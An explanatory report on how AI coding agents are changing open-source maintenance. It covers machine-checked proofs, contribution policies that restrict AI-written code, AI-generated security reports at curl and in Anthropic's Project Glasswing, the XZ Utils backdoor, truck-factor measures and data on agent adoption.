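Reviewers usually have to read code before they can trust it, but for some properties a mathematical proof can replace the reading. Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property, in a language that lets a computer check every step. It used to take experts years, so it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

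The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Fuzzing checks only the inputs it tries, while a proof covers every input within its stated limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of the small test programs that feed inputs to the libraries will end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

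*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, or about 750,000 for each test program. Nobody could review that much, and nobody needs to, because the checking program rejects any proof with a mistake. A maintainer could accept a proof from a stranger's agent without worrying about the sender's motives or effort, and would only have to read the statement it proves and the assumptions behind it. This removes most of the gap in effort between writing and reviewing for properties that people can state precisely.

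The guarantees in Anthropic's project are narrow. They hold only for inputs under 64 megabytes, for a simplified model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system, and for the paths through a library that the test programs use. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers or leak data. The flaw in Cloudflare's vinext that could show one user's private page to another would not have violated a no-crash property. The proofs also apply to particular compiled code, so when a contributor changes that code, an agent has to check whether the proof still works and repair it if not.

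Proving that a program is correct requires a specification of what it should do, and people get specifications wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a collection of programming problems used to test whether AI can write code and prove it correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. A specification is usually much shorter than its program, so it should take less time to review, but the reviewer needs the same knowledge of what users want and how the rest of the system behaves. With a proof, Lamb would no longer have to check whether a change to DataFusion met its specification, but he would still have to decide whether it solved a problem that users have.

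## How projects restrict outside contributions and where new maintainers come from

Most maintainers can't yet replace reading code with checking proofs, so many have tried to reduce how much code reaches them. The mildest rules only require contributors to say how they made a change, and the strictest ban all outside code. These rules save reviewing time, but projects have often found their next maintainers among the strangers who sent them code.

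### Rules about how contributors use AI

Popular projects that have written rules on AI mostly accept it, with conditions. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars (bookmarks from users) that had at least 100 commits and were still active in 2026. They searched the contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" and "AI", read the matches by hand, and looked for separate AI policy files. They found 118 projects with a policy.

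| Policy | Projects | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI-assisted contributions | 60 | 51% |
| Permits them without encouraging them | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages or forbids them | 26 | 22% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 60 | 51% |
| Requires a person to check the change and answer for it | 88 | 74% |

The search found no AI policy in the other 882 projects, so by this count fewer than 3% of the 1,000 discourage AI. The true share may be higher, because some projects keep their rules on websites that the search didn't cover.

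Answering for a change usually means that the contributor has read the code and can explain it. Ghostty, Hashimoto's terminal program, has a rule that people should not contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI's help. A rule that contributors disclose their use of AI is easier to comply with. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source maintainers at GitHub, writes that when reviewers know a change was AI-assisted, they can ask more about whether the contributor understands its trade-offs. The Linux distribution Fedora has a disclosure rule, and the Processing Foundation has added a checkbox for disclosure.

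Hora and Robbes found many of these rules vague, since they apply only when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part of the code. The rules also depend on contributors being honest, which became a problem for ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript code. ESLint began paying outsiders for substantial contributions in 2022 and had paid $51,180 by the end of 2025, nearly half of it that year. The team decided that AI-generated work didn't qualify and asked people to disclose it. According to ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026), only some did, and as models improved the maintainers found it harder to tell which work was AI-generated. Other people began accusing contributors of using AI, in public comments and private messages. The team ended the payments on 13 November 2026 because it was tired of investigating, not because of the cost.

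### An accepted issue before any code

Some projects require contributors to open an issue and get a maintainer's approval before they send code, as Excalidraw did when Ruiz wanted more arrowheads. Cabunoc Mayes gives Gemini CLI and Codex as examples, though Codex now refuses outside code, according to its guide. A maintainer can judge a short proposal faster than finished code, and the discussion shows whether the person understands the problem.

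This works only if a maintainer has to approve the issue, because any agent can link a pull request to one. Two-thirds of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied linked to an issue. Issues also take time to read, and Neil reports that they now often include an AI-generated analysis.

Godot, an open-source game engine, applies a version of this rule to newcomers. The Godot Foundation announced on 30 June 2026, in *Changes to our Contribution Policies*, that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests would need explicit permission to add a feature or substantially reorganise the code. Newcomers can still send bug fixes and documentation, which lets them learn the code while maintainers get to know them.

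### Caps on open pull requests

During 2026 GitHub added several settings that let projects enforce restrictions automatically.

| Date | New setting |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Turn pull requests off, or allow them only from collaborators |
| 17 June | Cap the number of pull requests each outsider may have open at once |
| 29 June | Allow only collaborators to open issues |
| 6 August | Apply the cap to all of an organisation's projects together |
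| 28 October | Exempt people from the cap by account age or number of merged pull requests |

The cap on open pull requests applies to everyone except collaborators, whom a project has added as members and who can change its code directly. Someone who reaches the cap has to close one of their pull requests, or wait for a maintainer to merge or close one, before opening another. GitHub (2026) counts pull requests opened by a person's agent but not drafts, and lets maintainers list trusted people who may exceed the cap.

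GitHub lets maintainers cap each user's open pull requests at any number from 1 to 1,000, according to Choinière (2026) in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, a message to fellow developers of the mapping program GRASS. Choinière left the list of trusted people exempt from the cap empty, so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that a cap on pull requests makes contributors choose their best work before a maintainer sees any of it. Tindle, the AutoGPT engineer, says in the article that he wants to review pull requests again because he knows the sender hasn't just opened five or ten bad ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says the cap helps with enthusiastic users who send many changes that need nearly identical review.

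GitHub chose these testimonials, and the post gives no figures on how many projects use the cap or what happened to their queues. DataFusion's queue kept growing with a cap of three. The cap applies to each project separately, so it doesn't stop an account from opening one pull request in each of several hundred projects. In June, GitHub was still exploring ways to detect such accounts.

### Vouching, and limits to collaborators

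Hashimoto built Vouch, a tool that keeps people from participating in a project until a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. GitHub calls it experimental and compares it with older systems, such as the Linux kernel's chain of sign-offs, in which people sign the changes they pass on. Newcomers have to contact a maintainer first, which gives an advantage to people who already know one.

A project that allows pull requests only from collaborators excludes even people with a long record of good changes, unless it gives them permission to change the code directly. If a project turns pull requests off altogether, GitHub (2026) says the pull requests tab disappears and nobody can see the old ones, so newcomers lose the record of how maintainers reasoned about past changes.

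The option to limit issues may matter more than either of these. When a project turns it on, people without write access can't create an issue from anywhere in the project, including its discussions (GitHub, 2026). Chiang, in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, gives this change more weight than the limits on pull requests, because issues are the main way that people who don't write code report problems. The small-team argument depends on those reports, since outsiders would report problems instead of contributing code.

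### Closing every outside pull request

Flue, Schott's framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request but keeps the idea behind it. A bug report or proposed fix becomes an issue, and a feature request becomes a discussion. MacManus compares this to treating contributions as sales leads. Schott says the next step is "trying to figure out the right way to bring people on". Ruiz also refuses outside pull requests to tldraw because he would rather write the code himself.

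### Bans on AI-generated code

A ban on AI-generated code restricts tools more than Flue's rule does, but it is less strict about who can contribute, since strangers can still submit code they write by hand. Godot announced rules that would limit AI to minor help, such as completing a line, and forbid AI-written text in conversations with maintainers. It already banned accounts that use autonomous agents. Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such policies, listed 221 widely used projects on 20 November 2026, of which 24 ban AI-generated contributions, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*.

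Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, went further in July 2026 by restricting which projects it will host. Its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI. Codeberg says about half of its active members voted. The rule applies to a project's code as a whole, so it doesn't directly forbid hosted projects from accepting AI-written fixes. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reports that money was one reason, because AI-written projects were using up storage and testing capacity while the price of a storage drive had risen from about €700 to €3,700. A month later, another hosting service, SourceHut (2026), announced that it would change its terms to deal with generative AI.

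The programmer Armin Ronacher objects that a hosting service should be predictable and reasonably neutral. He also says he couldn't tell what percentage of his own recent projects AI wrote. ESLint had the same difficulty with individual pull requests. Nobody can reliably tell from finished code how someone wrote it, so a ban mostly catches people who admit to using AI.

Miguel de Icaza offered Godot a small bug fix that his team already used in its own product. Godot rejected it after he disclosed that he had used AI. His team has made roughly 60 to 80 improvements to Godot, including this fix, and can keep them in its private copy because AI agents have made private copies easy to maintain. Godot protected its reviewers but lost a working fix and perhaps many more. A contributor who hid their use of AI might have got the same code accepted.

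### Why maintainers judge the sender

Maintainers don't have time to read every pull request, but they can check who sent one in seconds. Suppose a maintainer can review ten changes a week and receives twenty. Ten come from people the maintainer knows, and eight of those are worth merging. The other ten come from strangers, and two of those are worth merging. The maintainer can merge the most good changes by reviewing only the first ten. The two good changes from strangers then go unread, and the people who sent them don't build the track record that would have made them known to the maintainer.

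Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, breaks down the reasons for closing the flagged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' study. Maintainers and bots closed 94 of the 1,786 because of the contributor's profile, and 171 because they looked AI-written, with no further explanation. These make up about 15% of the total, but the real share may be higher because another 439 had no stated reason. Only about 4% of the contributors protested, which could mean that maintainers made few mistakes or that newcomers gave up quietly.

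A sender's profile is also a weak signal. Neil describes a recent contributor who had been almost inactive on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. Any account-age requirement a project is likely to set would let that account through but exclude a student who joined last month.

Some projects can test the code before anyone reviews it. Chiang reports that pull requests have not been a problem for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because nobody there reviews one until it has passed all 200 automated checks. The same rule applies to new and regular contributors. This approach requires unusually thorough tests, which still can't show whether a feature belongs in the program.

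### Where new maintainers come from

In *Contributing to open-source software in 2026*, Aman describes joining llama.cpp, a program for running AI models on ordinary computers, about a year earlier, when coding agents could answer technical questions but couldn't do the work. Newcomers therefore found unfamiliar code less intimidating but still had to write and test their changes by hand, and Aman learned the codebase through "the sweat" of doing so. Getting pull requests merged kept Aman motivated. Aman thinks this window has mostly closed, and that maintainers today will probably overlook even a solid pull request from a newcomer.

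Aman advises newcomers to email a maintainer. Aman started that way, when a llama.cpp maintainer explained on a call how to contribute something useful, and has since done the same for a couple of others. Projects still need newcomers who stay, because they need more people who can review. But private contact works best for people confident enough to write to a stranger, and a maintainer has time for only a few such calls.

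Reviewing newcomers' code used to be worthwhile partly because some of them became reviewers themselves. The Godot Foundation says this prospect made the tedious work rewarding, and that spending free time on reviews is much harder to justify when "your feedback on PRs is just being absorbed by a machine".

A rough calculation shows how agents change whether reviewing newcomers' work is worth the time. Suppose reviewing a newcomer's first change takes an hour, and one newcomer in 300 becomes a maintainer who gives the project five hours a week for two years. The project spends 300 hours and gets back 520. If agents triple the number of newcomers but the number who become maintainers stays the same, the project spends 900 hours to get the same 520, so reviewing everyone is no longer worthwhile. The number of newcomers to DataFusion has also roughly tripled, so Lamb had good reason to stop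 putting them first, even if he was right to put them first before.

Cabunoc Mayes proposes a way to keep mentoring without reviewing everyone's work. Maintainers should ask whether a contributor understands the problem (comprehension), has supplied what a reviewer needs (context) and keeps coming back (continuity). They can close pull requests that ignore the guidelines without feeling guilty, review the rest, and mentor only people who return. In the example, spending five minutes on each of the 900 newcomers and an hour on each of the 300 who follow the guidelines takes 375 hours, which makes reviewing worthwhile again. This works only if the future maintainers are among those 300, which is more plausible when projects select people for following the guidelines and coming back than when they select by account age.

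Cabunoc Mayes also argues that mentoring grows a community much faster than broadcasting to large audiences. If one person mentors two others every six months, and everyone they mentor does the same, the group triples each time and reaches 3^10 = 59,049 people after five years, assuming everybody stays. If only one in ten newcomers stayed, the group would grow by a fifth every six months and reach about six people. That may be enough for a small team. Five maintainers who each stay for five years need to recruit about one replacement a year.

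ESLint's record is some evidence that outside contributions bring in such people. Most first-time contributors hadn't known about the payments, but the payments attracted repeat contributions and eventually new team members, many of whom are still with the project. ESLint doesn't report how many newcomers stayed, so the one-in-300 figure above is an assumption. Nicholas Zakas, ESLint's creator, writes that nobody knows yet whether people who contribute with AI will become as dedicated.

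People can also join a project without writing code. Neil James, who maintained Balter's WordPress plugin while Balter was away, first got involved by reporting a bug. Flue's discussions and Lamb's plan to help DataFusion's users become contributors could bring in people like him. GitHub says it wants to explore how to make work such as sorting issues more visible, which would help maintainers recognise the people who do it. But Aman's experience suggests that newcomers who never submit code may take longer to learn how a program works.

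### When AI-written contributions help

De Icaza estimates that AI played some part in about 80% of the pull requests he now receives for SwiftTerm, his seven-year-old terminal library. He first saw AI-written fixes in other people's copies of the code, including one where someone had apparently had an agent work on all his open issues. None of those early fixes were worth merging, but the ones he gets now are roughly right, and he is grateful for them. Users who once sent only bug reports, which he fixed if he had a free evening, now send fixes too.

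He values a pull request mainly as evidence that someone ran into a real problem and cared enough to work on it, even if the code needs more work. Before reading it closely, he has both Claude and ChatGPT review it, and he says they find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He then tells the contributor what to change, or finishes the work himself if the person has disappeared. He pays for the AI reviews because not every contributor can afford the best models.

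SwiftTerm is much smaller than Godot, which makes this easier, and de Icaza sympathises with large projects that restrict contributions. Some of his own contributors paste his comments into a chatbot and send back the reply, and he says even an occasional one can enrage a maintainer. But his experience suggests that when contributors are real users, a project can lose more by restricting their code than by reviewing it. Lamb prefers changes from actual users for a similar reason.

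### Whether small teams are a choice

Schott and Ruiz chose not to accept outside code, and agents made that practical. Ruiz would prefer to write the code himself even if every stranger's pull request were good. The volume of submissions also played a part, since Flue's guide mentions AI slop from people with no lasting involvement in the project.

Most of the other restrictions are a defence against the volume of submissions. Godot says it was short of reviewers before the recent increase in AI-generated contributions, but had "successfully ignored" the problem until then. It has tightened its rules while trying to protect its supply of future maintainers, and Lamb limits newcomers' pull requests while planning to train more contributors. Of the 118 policies that Hora and Robbes collected, 92 allow AI-assisted code from outside, which also suggests that few projects want to work alone.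 If the flood of weak submissions stopped, Godot and DataFusion would have good reason to loosen their rules, while Flue and tldraw would probably stay closed.

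## Security reports and the fragility of projects with few maintainers

Flue and tldraw can close every stranger's pull request without putting anyone at risk. They can't safely ignore a report of a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker could exploit, because the bug is already on users' computers and other people may know about it. A project can't choose when these reports arrive, and only someone who understands the code can deal with them. Security work is therefore a better test than new features of whether a few maintainers are enough.

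The most detailed record comes from curl. Its 200 automated checks protect reviewers from bad pull requests but not from bad security reports. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Only seven people review its security reports, according to LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (2026).

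### From invented flaws to real ones

curl used to pay a bug bounty, a reward for each vulnerability that its maintainers confirmed. During 2025 AI slop became common among the reports, and Stenberg told LeadDev that by the middle of the year only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Ruling out an invented flaw takes someone who knows the code well, and because projects handle reports in private, few people can help. RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby language, was receiving ten times its earlier volume in February 2026 and had not seen a valid report in months.

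Stenberg announced the end of the bounty in January 2026 and stopped the payments on 1 February. He also moved reports from HackerOne, a site where researchers submit vulnerabilities, to GitHub. On 12 February Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* wrote that the number of reports had fallen, though slop had already appeared in the new inbox. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again* that the move to GitHub was a mistake and that curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

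From then on the reports were very different. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, that nearly all involved AI, and that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. A period that brought 100 reports and 5 real vulnerabilities in mid-2025 would now bring 200 reports and about 31 real vulnerabilities.

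Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain the improvement, and better AI models are a likelier cause. When Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon, people from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, described the same trend. Maintainers who hadn't seen it had less reason to reply.

The better reports brought more work, because for each real vulnerability the maintainers have to judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out which version introduced it, and publish an advisory for users. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg, who normally works 50-hour weeks, was working more than ever, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

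### A month without reports

The curl maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July (Stenberg 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). They made an exception for customers with paid support contracts and kept ordinary issues and pull requests open. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until 3 August.

Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and were reviewing features they had neglected. No company bought a support contract to get through July, and he concludes from this that commercial users weren't worried. The feared rush of reports in August did not come. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week, one of which was a confirmed low-severity vulnerability.

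So a small team could stop for a month without visible harm, although Stenberg said in August that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. The timing was also partly lucky. On 15 September, six weeks after curl reopened, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years. If she had been ready to report it on 1 July, nobody would have looked at it for more than a month.

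### Forty-five reports in one email

The researcher had used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding vulnerabilities in open-source projects. curl signed up for it in October and on 5 November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one came with a suggested patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

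Thus 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified something worth fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Smaller scans had given similar results. In May, an analysis with Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the curl team accepted one after several hours of work. In June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reported that an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits had spent a week on curl and found 22 issues, and that the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

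Many of the November reports came with a patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote his account. He notes that AI tends to find bugs no user has run into, so many of them hardly matter in practice.

He still thinks curl can't ignore such reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities that would leave users exposed. Several maintainers also sell support that includes secure releases. And if curl refuses to register a genuine vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it.

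Instead, curl has opened the work to outsiders. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a low- or medium-severity flaw has had to report it as a public GitHub issue, where others can comment, suggest a fix or check one. Only serious flaws stay private. More than 90% of the submissions of recent years would have been public under this rule. Stenberg accepts that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, but he hopes more people will share the load. According to the small-team argument, agents will make outside help with code unnecessary, but curl is asking for more of it even though it has some of the best AI tools available.

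### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reports the vulnerabilities to their maintainers. The table combines the May figures that Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* with the figures Anthropic (2026) published in November.

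| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received them | 281 | 680 |
| Findings that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Many of the November findings were recent, so 12% makes maintainers look slower than they are. The 1,596 findings that maintainers already had in May are a fairer measure. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them in more than five months, much longer than the 90 days that researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw.

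The other 61% are not all open vulnerabilities, because Anthropic misses some fixes that projects release without an advisory, and some of its findings were wrong or trivial. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic had evidently reported the same bug to some maintainers more than once.

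Outside security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, though these include flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Similarly, 91% of curl's November reports identified some problem, but curl accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer sells its own vulnerability data, but the pattern agrees with curl's experience. Maintainers therefore have to decide for themselves which reports are urgent.

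Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch. That average can only cover bugs that had been patched, 75 out of 530 at that point, so it probably reflects the best-staffed projects and the easiest fixes. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches, which suggests that many reports came without a usable patch.

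Companies patched their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, nearly three times as many as the 281 open-source projects in the May count had patched combined. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it. Anthropic says its business customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks partly because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

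Sending a fix with each report may help. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs it has reported across 70 open-source codebases, most with a pull request. Maintainers had merged 466 fixes by late October, or 23% of the reports. That is about twice Glasswing's share, but the bugs and projects differ, and one network tool, Scapy, makes up much of the list. Maintainers also still have to review each fix.

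### When one person holds the keys

Anyone who can publish new versions of a program can put code on its users' computers. XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, shows how this can go wrong when a project has too few maintainers. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, maintained it almost alone. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly. Collin, who had said publicly that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, gradually gave Jia Tan the right to change the code and publish releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his computer had become slightly slow and found the backdoor before the new versions had reached most users.

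Both sides of the debate can cite this case. Jia Tan earned trust by sending good patches, a route that tldraw and Flue have closed. Ruiz suspects that a few of the accounts sending slop are trying to build credibility for a similar attack, though he calls this his "tin foil hat" theory. But Collin gave a stranger access because he was exhausted and had nobody else. An agent could have done much of the work Jia Tan offered to do, making Collin less dependent on help, but it could not have taken over responsibility for the project if he had stopped.

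By contrast, Jazzband, a collective that maintained Python projects, let every member change the code of every project. Over ten years, 3,135 people joined. On 14 March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it was closing, citing the flood of AI-generated spam as one reason (Jazzband, 2026). He had designed the collective for a world in which the worst outcome was someone accidentally merging the wrong pull request, and he no longer thought it safe to give access to everyone who asked.

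The other reason was older than coding agents. Thousands of people could change the code, but every permission change, new project lead and infrastructure decision went through Leidel, who became what the announcement calls a "single point of failure" for 71 projects. Volunteers offered to help run Jazzband but drifted away, which Leidel blames on the lack of a structure to support them. Projects that needed an administrator had to wait, and some left. Several have moved to Django Commons, which has five administrators for 15 active projects. Leidel knows of no similar home for projects unrelated to Django, a web framework.

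### Faster patches and fewer accounts

Supporters of small teams can reply that agents help maintainers fix flaws faster. Curl provides some support for this: AI tools led to 200–300 bug fixes in the 8–10 months before May, and AI reviewers catch mistakes before they are merged. Machine-checked proofs may eventually rule out some kinds of flaw altogether. But other steps often take longer than writing the patch. The curl team confirmed September's serious flaw within hours and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. It had shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six and chose not to hurry further, to avoid causing new problems. The release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities. Users then still had to install it. Stenberg also says that whenever curl publishes fixes, researchers use AI models to search them for similar mistakes, and attackers can do the same.

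The other reply is that fewer people with access means fewer accounts for an attacker to take over. Suppose each account has a chance q of being compromised in a year, and each person has a chance u of being unreachable on a given day, all independently. With n key holders, the chance that an attacker gets at least one account is 1 − (1 − q)^n, and the chance that nobody is reachable is u^n. With illustrative values of 1% for q and 10% for u, this gives:

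| Key holders | At least one account compromised in a year | Nobody reachable on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 39.5% | practically never |

A second key holder adds little risk of a break-in and removes most of the risk that nobody is available, whereas going from five to fifty mainly helps attackers. The reply is therefore a good argument for having a few key holders but a poor one for having only one, as in Collin's case. If a project with five also requires two of them to approve each release, an attacker needs two accounts, and the yearly risk of a break-in falls from 4.9% to about 0.1%.

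The calculation covers only who has release rights. People without those rights can still check reports, write fixes and test them, so curl can keep a small security team for serious flaws and invite everyone to work on the minor ones. The calculation also assumes that maintainers become unavailable independently. A flood of reports overloads all of a project's maintainers at once, as happened to curl last spring, and five maintainers may then be no more able than one to handle an urgent report.

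## Who does the work, before and since coding agents

Projects with very few maintainers were common long before coding agents, so curl's seven security reviewers and Lasse Collin's years alone with XZ Utils don't necessarily show that open source is already shrinking to small teams. Finding out what agents have changed requires knowing how people shared the work without them.

### Small teams before AI

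In Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* (2019), Nadia Eghbal argued that large communities such as Linux's were the exception. She cited a 2014 estimate that 93% of the modules on npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, had a single maintainer. Contributor totals can hide how few people do most of the work. Fastlane, a tool for releasing mobile apps, listed over 900 contributors, but four developers made more than 70% of its commits in 2018. The data-analysis library pandas listed over 1,400, and four of them made nearly half of that year's commits.

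Eghbal also cited a 2016 study of popular GitHub projects in which nearly half of all contributors had contributed only once and together made less than 2% of the commits. A project that refuses one-off changes therefore loses very little code, but it may lose future maintainers if some of those people would have come back.

Many small teams also had too much to do. Godot's users opened 9,471 issues in 2018, about 182 a week, when the project had only two core developers by its own count. Its shortage of reviewers therefore goes back many years.

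#### Calculating a truck factor

Researchers measure how dependent a project is on a few people with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of the code without anyone who knows it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's history. They first give each person who has changed a file a score for how well that person probably knows it:

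3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + C)

F is 1 if the person created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the person made to it, and C is the number that other people made. The weights come from earlier research that asked professional programmers how well they knew particular code. A person counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

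The algorithm then removes the person who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

Suppose a project has ten files. A is the only author of six, B of three and C of one. Removing A leaves six files without an author, so the truck factor is 1. It would still be 1 if 200 other people had each corrected a spelling mistake, because one small change to someone else's file doesn't make a person an author. But if B were also an author of two of A's files, removing A would leave only four files without an author, so the algorithm would have to remove B as well, and the truck factor would be 2.

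Avelino and colleagues found a truck factor of 1 or 2 in 65% of 133 popular GitHub projects. They also asked developers from 67 of the projects about the results. Of the valid answers, 84% agreed at least partly with the list of main authors, but only 53% with the truck factor. Eghbal's statement that nearly two-thirds of popular projects have one or two maintainers probably comes from this study. If so, the figure describes how many people know the code, and a project can have more maintainers than that.

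#### Who creates the value

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, estimated that rewriting widely used open-source software would cost $4.15 billion if it were done once, and $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the software had to write it for itself. They attributed 96% of the larger figure to 5% of the developers.

The second measure depends heavily on how many companies use a program. If two libraries each cost $10,000 to write, one with a single user is worth $10,000 and one with 10,000 users is worth $100 million, though the popular library's developers may have worked no harder or better. The 96% therefore shows that companies depend on the work of few people, which is a reason to worry about those people leaving. It doesn't show that those people could have managed without outside help.

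### How many projects use agents

The main estimates of agent use come from traces that agents leave on GitHub, such as instruction files, co-author lines in commits, and pull requests from an agent's account. For *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 projects in February. For *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), they repeated the search in April and added projects created since the end of August 2025. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), Zarzycki counted instruction files in popular, recently active projects in October.

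| Projects | Date | Estimated share using agents |
|---|---|---|
| 128,018 established projects | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| 127,670 established projects | April 2026 | 26–33% |
| 12,794 new projects | April 2026 | 72–76% |
| 22,854 popular, active projects | October 2026 | 26% (instruction files only) |

For the low end of each range, Robbes and colleagues count the projects where they found traces of agents, and for the high end they add an estimate of the projects they missed. Among the new projects, 7,680 had agent files or signs of them, and another 1,510 had traces only in their commits, which together make up 72% of the sample. Only 73% of the projects with agent files also had traces in their commits, so the researchers assume that the commit search misses agents in the other projects at the same rate. Dividing 1,510 by 0.73 gives about 2,060 projects, which raises the total to 76%.

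The sample of new projects probably leans towards agent users, because a project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within about seven months to be included, which is easier to reach with an agent. The new projects had far fewer contributors than the established ones but often as much code. This fits the small-team argument, although projects a few months old have had little time to attract contributors. One developer created more new repositories with agent traces during the study than Microsoft did.

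Use has also grown quickly since April. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of whether companies now build software instead of buying it, counted 16.46 million public commits in September that credited an AI tool, about 20 times as many as the same search found a year earlier. Copies of repositories inflate that count, and agents that leave no credit line lower it.

Among popular projects, agent use rises with popularity. Zarzycki found instruction files in 23% of the least popular group in his sample and in 60% of the 89 projects with the most stars. Other evidence also suggests that popular projects are a poor guide to the rest. Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, studied 116,211 repositories with agent activity and looked for files and settings that guide the agents. They found them in 65% of the popular repositories,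 which made up 2.4% of the total, but estimate that only 22% of all the repositories have them.

### Who works with the agents

A project can adopt coding agents without most of its contributors working with them. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) studied 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex and Claude Code produced in 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. The typical project had one or two such pull requests in those three months. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors took part in any of them by reviewing, commenting, editing or merging.

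That percentage understates participation because the researchers counted everyone who had ever committed code as a contributor. A project with 200 contributors over its history, eight of them still active, would have a participation rate of 4% even if all eight worked with agents. The same definition partly explains the finding that small projects involve a larger share of their contributors.

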